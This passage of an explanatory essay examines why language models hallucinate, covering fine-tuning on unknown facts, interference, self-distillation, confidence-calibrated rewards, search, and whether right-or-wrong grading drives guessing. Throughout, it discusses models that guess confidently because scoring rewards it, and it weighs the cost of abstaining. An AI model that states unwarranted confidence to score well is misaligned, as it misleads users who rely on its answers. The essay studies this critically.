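Here accuracy is in per cent, k is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has fitted, and u is the same share for unknown facts. A model that fits a training set of only known facts has a predicted accuracy of 44.2 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent for one that fits a set of only unknown facts.

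Training on unknown facts also made models worse at recalling facts they had seemed to know well. A model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6 per cent of the best-known test questions correctly at the point where the researchers would normally have stopped training, but only 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data. Either stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the training set avoided most of the harm.

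*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests an explanation other than a learned habit of guessing. The researchers reproduced the effect in newer open models, where accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points. They then trained models on invented facts about two kinds of name. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city in Greece, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42".

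Learning about places like Bergadena made the models forget facts about real cities such as Milan, and they forgot more as the number of new facts grew. With random codes, they forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Both kinds of fact were equally new to the models, so a general habit of guessing should have developed in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb the stored representations of similar old ones.

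Their remedy also fits that explanation. They saved a copy of the model after brief training on known facts, then penalized the model whenever its token probabilities moved away from the copy's. This technique, called self-distillation, cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses, accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak with self-distillation, compared with 7.4 without it.

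These experiments leave part of the original suspicion untested. Both studies mainly measure accuracy on facts a model could be expected to get right, and Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a new error on a question the model used to answer correctly. These measures can't show how training affects how often a model declines a question it has never been able to answer. The same assistant could both forget facts and habitually guess.

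### Rewarding a model for knowing its limits

Training can push in the other direction if the reward depends on confidence as well as correctness. In 2025, Damani and colleagues asked a model to give an answer and a stated confidence s between 0 and 1. The reward was

c − (s − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10 per cent confidence loses only 0.01.

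If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence s equals q, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. That maximum is q², which rises with q, so choosing a surely wrong answer and correctly reporting zero confidence earns less than choosing an answer that might be right and reporting its confidence accurately. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so it does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

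On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy stayed almost the same. The trained model still answers every question, but a program can now withhold any answer whose confidence is below L/(1 + L), which is 75 per cent when L = 3.

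Commercial models can also abstain often. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a false answer to only about 4 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions it fails to answer correctly, though we can't tell from the published rate how Google achieved this.

### What search changes

A search engine can give a model facts it lacks, which calibrated training doesn't do. On HalluHard, search roughly halved the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5. A system with search also falls outside the assumptions of the proof by Xu and colleagues.

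Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing and answers are graded only as right or wrong, a guess still has a better expected score than "I don't know". Some answers, such as the birthday of a person who has never published it, are not on the web.

### Who sets the penalty?

Outside a test, hardly anyone tells a chatbot how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions that don't state a penalty for errors have the advantage of resembling what users type. Someone has to choose a default level of confidence at which the model answers, and the right level depends on the use. A person looking for quiz ideas may want a guess that is 40 per cent likely to be right, but a nurse checking a dose does not. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above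 a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with any penalty for errors above zero, so it doesn't settle whether a model should answer at 10 per cent confidence or only at 90 per cent.

Error counts also leave out what users lose when a model abstains. The consistency check removed ten right answers per hundred questions from Gemini's output. Abstaining also leaves the task unfinished, an objection Liu and colleagues illustrate with their web agent that doesn't make the payment.

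A model can also give a reply that falls between a flat answer and a refusal to answer, such as saying "probably 1859", giving only the decade, or asking what the user means. A careful person would often reply this way, but a scoring system with three categories has no category for such replies. Kalai and colleagues describe their own categories as deliberately simple.

### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

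Right-or-wrong grading would reward guessing, and models do guess, but that doesn't establish that the grading causes the guessing. Kalai and colleagues did not train any models. They gave finished models different prompts, so their experiment shows which techniques would score well under each scoring rule, but not that any developer rejected a technique because of its score. The two OpenAI models probably differ in many ways besides the incentives behind them. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so that accuracy score can't have been decisive in the release.

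In the announcement, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They describe an indirect influence, in which developers use scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms. This is plausible, but several other causes could each make a model guess even if every leaderboard gave credit for abstaining. Human raters may prefer confident replies, the example responses in instruction tuning nearly always contain an answer, and people on the web seldom post to say that they don't know something.

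A direct test would be to post-train one base model many times with small variations, then select the version with the highest accuracy and the version with the best score after a penalty for errors. If the version selected for accuracy guessed more on new questions, the choice of score would be the cause. The experiment by Damani and colleagues comes closest, because it changed the reward and kept the rest of the training much the same. It gives good evidence that the reward affects how well a model reports its own uncertainty. The further claim that public leaderboards lead developers to choose the wrong rewards still rests mainly on argument.
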